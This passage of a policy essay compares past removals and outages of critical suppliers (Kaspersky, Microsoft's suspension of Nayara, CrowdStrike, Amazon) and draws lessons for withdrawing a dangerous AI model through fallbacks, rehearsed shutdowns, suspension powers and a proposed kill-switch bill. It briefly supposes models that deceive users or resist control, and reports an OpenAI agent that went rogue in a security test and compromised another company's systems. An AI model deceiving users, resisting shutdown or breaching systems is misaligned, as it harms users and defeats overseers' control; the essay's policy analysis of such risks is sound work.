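The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, took full effect about 100 days after it was announced. The Commerce Department announced it on 20 June 2024. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new customers a month later and stop sending updates on 29 September.

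The ban applied to Kaspersky as the seller, so customers could legally keep its antivirus software. But antivirus software that no longer receives updates soon misses new viruses, so most people had a good reason to stop using it. The government had already made its own agencies remove Kaspersky software, starting in 2017.

In September 2024 Kaspersky transferred about a million American customers to UltraAV, a product from another company. On many computers Kaspersky's software deleted itself and installed the replacement automatically. Some customers who had missed the emails about the change saw an unfamiliar program and thought they had a virus.

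A cloud provider could replace a dangerous AI model in much the same way. If 200 banks reach the model through the provider's interface, the provider could send their requests to a different model overnight, without any bank having to act. The banks would then be screening payments with a model they had never tested. Replacing an antivirus program carries less risk, because most users need it only to block known viruses and a competitor's product does roughly the same job.

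### Nayara Energy's eight days without Microsoft

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara owns one of India's largest refineries, which has about 8% of the country's refining capacity. It also owns more than 6,000 petrol stations.

Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that it had paid for its licences in full. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the service. Microsoft restored it on 30 July, before the court had ruled.

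The refinery did not need Outlook to process crude oil, so it kept running and the disruption was mostly to communications. The harm would have been far more serious if Microsoft had also supplied an AI model that controlled the refinery's temperatures.

Microsoft needed nobody's permission to suspend service to Nayara, and neither company's importance to India prevented it. Nayara's size may have encouraged Microsoft to restore service, although the lawsuit is enough to explain that. Suspending service this quickly would be useful in a safety emergency, but restoring it as quickly could be dangerous, because a developer that had withdrawn a model for deceiving users might face a lawsuit from a refinery within a week, before it had finished investigating.

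### Losses without notice

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

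Most banks coped well with the CrowdStrike outage. India's central bank found that it caused minor disruptions at only ten of the banks and finance companies it supervised, partly because few of them used CrowdStrike. The London Stock Exchange's news service failed, but trading continued. The FCA later reported that firms recovered more easily if they had already mapped their important services and the suppliers those services depended on.

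Public services and airlines had a harder time. More than half of the GP practices in England use a records system that went down, so doctors took notes on paper and spent the following days entering them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. The software that assigned crews to its aircraft could not catch up with the changes, although the aircraft themselves were fine.

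CrowdStrike was not a designated provider when it caused a worldwide failure, because neither the EU nor the UK had published a list. It is on neither list now, so a supplier can cause a failure on that scale without being designated as critical to finance.

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began with a software fault in Virginia. Amazon fixed the fault in about three hours, but its services took around 15 hours to recover fully. The outage affected Britain because some Amazon services used in Europe depend on systems in Virginia. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble using their accounts, and the tax authority's website was also affected.

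Most customers waited. A bank that expects its cloud provider to recover the same day has little reason to begin a risky move to another one. The Treasury Committee asked the government why it had not yet designated Amazon as a critical third party. The designation came nine months later, but an earlier one probably would not have prevented the fault in Amazon's own automation.

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Fire, water and power loss slowed repairs, so waiting for them was a poor strategy, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank was among the companies whose apps stopped working.

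Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. Drones damaged two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. A bank that kept its backup in a second zone could have lost both copies. Moving data abroad also raised a legal problem, because the Emirates' rules generally require banks to keep their main customer records in the country.

### The cases side by side

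| Case | Who decided | Planned time | Actual time | Cost | Main delay | Role of critical status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | President and Secretary of War | 180 days | About 90% done after 188 days | Anthropic feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Use in combat, testing, retraining | None, though the risk label made contractors leave quickly |
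| Huawei in UK 5G networks | Government | About seven and a half years | Deadline is the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion | Replacing equipment on masts | Importance of the networks favoured a slow removal |
| Huawei in small US networks | Congress and regulator | One year from first payment | Many unfinished after four years | $4.98 billion | Lack of money | Sector status brought no funding |
| Kaspersky in the US, 2024 | Commerce Department | About 100 days | About 100 days | Kaspersky lost its US business | Little | None |
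| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | No notice | Immediate, reversed after eight days | Lost email and legal costs | None | None visible |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Nobody | No notice | About ten days to recover | $500 million at Delta alone | Repairs by hand | None |
| Amazon outage, 2025 | Nobody | No notice | About 15 hours to recover | Mostly lost business | Restarting dependent services | Amazon not yet designated in the EU or UK |
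| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Iran | No notice | Longer than the 2025 outage | Damaged buildings and lost business | Physical repairs, limits on moving data | None visible |

When a government wanted something removed, giving the order was usually quick. Finding a replacement and getting people to use it took most of the time. Trump and Hegseth took a day to give their order. Britain had to pass a law first, but operators were already planning the work while Parliament debated it.

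The Pentagon case shows this best because one order applied to very different users. The Marine Corps could refuse Claude within three weeks because it had other options for Maven or could do without, but forces in Iran could not. A uniform 180-day deadline would have been longer than the Marines needed and, as it turned out, slightly too short for the last tenth of the classified work.

The table contains little evidence about designation, because no authority in these cases removed a supplier it had formally named as critical. The Pentagon's conduct suggests officials will hesitate to give up a system they rely on, even after calling it a national security risk. But they hesitated even though the system had not been designated as critical, so dependence alone was enough to slow them down.

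### Safe enough to keep using

All the planned removals depended on the assumption that customers could safely keep using the product until they had replaced it, which would not hold in an emergency withdrawal. The Pentagon objected to Claude's restrictions but trusted its answers enough to use them in a war. British ministers thought they could manage the risk from Huawei's existing equipment for seven more years. If either had believed that the technology was already causing serious harm, a long phase-out would have made no sense.

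Suppose 200 banks have to remove a fraud model that wrongly releases ten payments a day at each bank. If they stop using it at a steady rate over 180 days, each bank uses the model for another 90 days on average, and together they release 180,000 payments that they should have held. If they all stop within three days, the figure is at most 6,000, but some will have no replacement.

The long timetables therefore reflect how much time officials were willing to allow when haste seemed more dangerous than delay, not how fast a removal could go. The Pentagon might have stopped using Claude within a week if the model had started giving false coordinates, though its analysts would then have had to work by hand during a war.

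In most outages, everyone expected the service to return, so outages mislead in the other direction by suggesting that banks can survive a sudden loss. Doctors can write notes on paper for three days if they know they will be able to type them up afterwards, but they would need a different plan if the records system might never come back. The Gulf attacks are a better guide to that problem. None of the outages tested whether anyone would notice a faulty system that kept running.

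The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all wanted the work, and the dispute over Anthropic's contract gave no reason to distrust their models. If the problem had instead been a fault in a training method that all four companies used, switching to a competitor would not have removed the danger and would have added months of retraining.

Finally, the Pentagon wanted to leave its supplier, Anthropic, which was prepared to keep serving it in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei had discussed a "smooth transition" with officials in case they could not agree. In a safety emergency, the developer may be the one that wants to stop. If Anthropic had discovered in April that Claude was deliberately misleading its users, it would have had to choose between leaving a dangerous model in use during a war and switching it off despite the President's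 threat to punish the company if it did not help with the phase-out.

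## Designating a provider while keeping it removable

A developer would face an easier choice if its customers had prepared for a shutdown before they came to depend on the model. Large banks already have to write resolution plans, known as living wills, for their own collapse. These plans are the most developed precedent for designating a company as critical while keeping it removable.

### What living wills contain

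The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest American banking groups to submit plans explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. Each plan covers the group's ownership, debts, main contracts and most important trading partners. Federal Reserve (2025) lists 64 groups that had to submit plans by July 2025: the eight largest American ones and 56 foreign ones.

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, review the plans together. They can find "shortcomings" or more serious "deficiencies". A bank that doesn't fix a deficiency can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth, and the regulators can eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected plans from five of the eight largest American banking groups. Wells Fargo's second attempt also failed, so the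 regulators temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units. They found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

### What happened in 2023

Credit Suisse was the first giant bank to fail with a finished plan for handling its failure. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how the Swiss regulator, FINMA, began preparing intensively with foreign authorities in the summer of 2022. FINMA valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and cut the time it needed to carry out the plan to five days, down from between seven and ten. By Sunday 19 March 2023, it was ready to wipe out the shareholders and turn more than 50 billion francs of debt into new shares, a step called bail-in. The bank would have reopened on Monday with far more capital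 than large banks normally hold.

The government chose a sale to UBS instead. It needed an emergency decree to override the shareholders of both banks, and it guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Officials feared that a bail-in would spread panic through markets that American bank failures had already shaken.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that regulators will almost never try an untested tool during a panic. The Board wrote the international standards that the Swiss plan followed, so it had an interest in defending them. But in both accounts, the plan was ready and officials preferred something else. Officials with a finished plan for shutting down an AI model might do the same.

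The American banks were less prepared. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan three months before it failed, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. Signature Bank was not yet required to file one. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The bank had not tested its access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and struggled to arrange them when it needed them.

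FDIC staff, by contrast, had practised setting up "bridge banks", temporary companies that keep a failed bank's services running. They set up two within days. The government still had to guarantee deposits above the normal insurance limit.

### What an AI developer could copy

| Part of a bank's preparation | Use for withdrawing an AI model |
|---|---|
| List of critical services, contracts and customers | High, because it shows whom to warn and what each customer would lose |
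| Files that regulators can open at short notice | High, if they include test results and the location of every running copy |
| Standing group of foreign regulators | High, because one model may serve banks in many countries |
| Emergency government loans | Some, as a precedent for reserving computing power for a fallback model |
| Bridge bank | Some, if the temporary company runs an older, safer model |
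| Bail-in | None, because new capital doesn't change how a model behaves |

Timing would also be harder. The FDIC typically closes a bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, but an AI model that screens payments runs all weekend.

Zhang also objects that living wills cover one bank at a time and so help little when the whole system is in trouble. A developer's plan would have the same weakness if it relied on customers moving to a rival whose model turned out to share the fault.

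### Designating a function instead of a company

A government could designate overnight fraud screening at large banks as critical, without naming the company that provides it. Whoever did the screening would have certain duties, and a supplier would no longer have them once the bank replaced it. No company would hold a lasting title that it could advertise or officials might feel obliged to defend. CISA, the American infrastructure security agency, took a step in this direction in 2019 when it listed 55 "national critical functions", such as generating electricity and supplying water.

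The main drawback is that regulators would have to keep track of who performs each function, because they would still need to know whom to send an emergency order to. They would have to update their records whenever a bank changed models.

People who want to regulate developers directly would object. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that rules based on particular models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and that governments should regulate the large companies that develop it. This is a good argument for supervising how a developer trains and tests its models, but it is less persuasive for fallbacks, because a hospital and a bank need different ones even if they use the same model. A law could therefore attach fallback duties to the function and make the developer responsible for shutting the model down.

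A law can also avoid naming companies by setting a threshold that applies automatically. In a hypothetical case from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a start-up's own engineers and lawyers can tell that the law will cover it because its next training run will use about four times the computing power the law specifies. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it measures the scale of training rather than how much anyone depends on the resulting model, so a small model that screened payments at 200 banks could fall below the threshold.

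No government appears to have tested whether designating functions makes suppliers easier to remove. The case for designating functions rests mostly on evidence that investors responded when authorities named individual banks.

### A working fallback before critical use

European banks already need exit plans for important services. A stricter rule would forbid a bank to use an AI model for critical work until the bank had shown it could do the work some other way. American hospitals follow a similar rule for electricity, which requires them to have emergency generators and run them under load every month.

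The best argument for acting before the model is in use is that changing course becomes more expensive over time, as Pendleton and colleagues warn in their December 2026 Carnegie paper. The paper takes established practices for adopting new technology safely and applies them to AI in critical infrastructure, with recommendations for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. They think the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of building in resilience now. They also warn that power companies increasingly need AI, while AI needs electricity, water and telephone networks. A utility's fallback should therefore work without the data centre that the utility supplies.

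Banks would object to the expense. The Dublin bank's five extra reviewers might cost €300,000 a year. If an unprepared withdrawal would cost the bank €10 million more than a prepared one, the reviewers are worth paying for when the chance of a withdrawal is above 3% a year. At 1%, the bank would save money by taking the risk. But this calculation leaves out the harm to shops and customers whose payments would be delayed, and that harm is the main reason to make the fallback compulsory. Developers might object too, since the rule would slow their sales to hospitals and banks.

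Critics can reply that such preparation is wasteful, and recent American policy gives them some support. In June 2026 the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said he was sceptical of "lengthy narrative plans" about hypothetical failures, the ABA Banking Journal reports. Later that month the FDIC proposed to simplify its separate planning rule for individual banks, under which Silicon Valley Bank had filed. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) reports that the change would remove more than half the required content. It would also exempt 16 of the 48 banks that now have to file, and the American Bankers Association welcomed it (ABA Banking Journal (2026)).

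Fallbacks can also decay when nobody uses them. NYU Langone hospital in New York had backup generators in 2012, but they failed when Hurricane Sandy flooded the building, and staff had to evacuate more than 300 patients. The Dublin bank's old fraud software would decay less noticeably, as criminals invented tricks it wasn't built to detect.

Regulators can also weaken the requirement itself over time. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) notes that the FDIC expanded its planning rule after the 2023 bank failures and is now cutting it back.

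These are good reasons to judge a fallback by whether it works and spend less time on written plans. Hill's idea for banks would do this. According to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026), larger banks could pay lower insurance premiums if they showed they could quickly give the FDIC the files and system access it would need. A regulator could similarly reward a bank for sending 2% of its payments through the old software every day. This would keep staff in practice, and the bank would soon notice if the software had stopped catching fraud.

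### Rehearsed shutdowns

Using a fallback every day shows that it works on a small scale, but a rehearsal can test what happens when all users lose the model at once. The developer might cut off one bank for an hour on a quiet Sunday, then ten banks a month later, and eventually all 200. Only the larger exercises would reveal that ten banks were relying on the same backup supplier.

The best evidence for practising comes from the 2023 bank failures, in which the FDIC's rehearsed staff coped better than Silicon Valley Bank. Technology companies also rehearse failure on live systems. For more than a decade, Netflix has shut down some of its servers during working hours to check that its service keeps running.

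Recent plans for AI emergencies also recommend exercises. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers decide beforehand who must be told about a dangerous model and train regularly for that situation. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that one failed component does not bring down the rest. A company could pass these exercises, like Britain's scenario tests, without ever stopping a model.

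A live rehearsal can go wrong and cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so banks would probably resist any exercise involving real payments. Developers would resist taking the blame for delays. Starting with small exercises reduces the danger but takes longer.

Officials also need practice. Zhang proposes extending the American resolution rules to firms just below the largest, so that regulators can gain experience where a mistake would be less disastrous. The British sale of Silicon Valley Bank's local subsidiary supports this idea. The Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the small subsidiary, which had £11.6 billion in assets, to HSBC for £1 in a single weekend. An AI regulator could likewise issue its first withdrawal order against a faulty model with five business customers. Small developers could fairly complain that they were being used to train regulators.

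### Authority for a short suspension

Officials may be more willing to stop a model for three days than permanently. A law could let a regulator suspend any model for up to 72 hours on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for an extension. British regulators can already give immediate directions, but only to designated companies, and EU supervisors would mostly have to act bank by bank.

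Stock exchanges offer a precedent for automatic triggers. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the market falls 7% in a day, without waiting for an official to decide. This happened four times in March 2020. But a badly chosen trigger can make a crisis worse. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped.

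*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" of this kind for accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. If a model is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned escalation, from isolating the model to cutting off networks and, in the worst case, electricity. The framework is meant for catastrophes far larger than a faulty fraud model, but it also argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it, which applies at any scale. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the Swiss decision, in which officials feared the consequences even though FINMA had prepared the procedure.

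According to the same paper, ending containment before removing the threat leaves everyone facing the same threat again. A suspension that expires automatically after 72 hours risks this, because the developer of a deceptive model might need three weeks to find the fault. Alex Sobel's rejected British amendment would have required data centres to take monitoring and mitigation measures before restarting, according to TechRound.

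In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security standing authority to slow or stop a model. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The bill would generally cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, if their developers earn at least $500 million a year from them. According to Lieu, penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

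Somani and colleagues had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The bill would set some. The department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). If a fraud model wrongly released ten payments of $1,000 a day at each of 200 banks, the damage would take 50 days to reach $100 million. The department could act sooner by treating the fault as a loss of control, which Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend.

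The bill had not passed by late November, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the new Congress convened (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, but President Trump had already threatened to veto their legislation (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

Developers disagree about how much power the government should have. The Institute for Security and Technology compares two proposals from 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, while the outside evaluator in OpenAI's could not block a release. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic would limit the rules to very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending.

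A minister who could suspend any model for three days might also abuse that power, for example by threatening to use it during a contract dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Quick court review would reduce that risk, and publishing the reasons for each suspension afterwards would make abuse easier to detect.

China may find it easier to give officials this kind of authority. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security among the risks it covers, according to The Strategist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on the country's existing emergency system, which already assigns responsibilities and requires preparation. A country with such a system would not have to decide during an AI emergency which ministry was in charge.

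### A designation that expires

A designation could lapse after three years unless regulators renewed it. They would have to check regularly whether customers still depended on the provider, and a company could not treat its place on the list as permanent. The work would be modest, since EU supervisors already update their list every year.

Regulators might object that a designation could end just before they needed it. If a British cloud provider's designation ended the day before its most popular model proved dangerous, regulators could no longer direct the provider. A law could prevent this by keeping emergency powers in force for a year after the designation ended.

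Expiry also achieves little if renewal becomes routine, as it did with the 90-day orders for the Campbell coal plant. But GE Capital's release from the American list shows that a review can lead to removal when a company has changed substantially.

Renewal could depend on a successful withdrawal exercise, but a provider that failed must stay on the list, because removal would end oversight of the providers that most needed it. A better penalty would be to bar the provider from taking on new critical customers until it passed. It would lose sales, and the number of banks that depended on it would stop growing.
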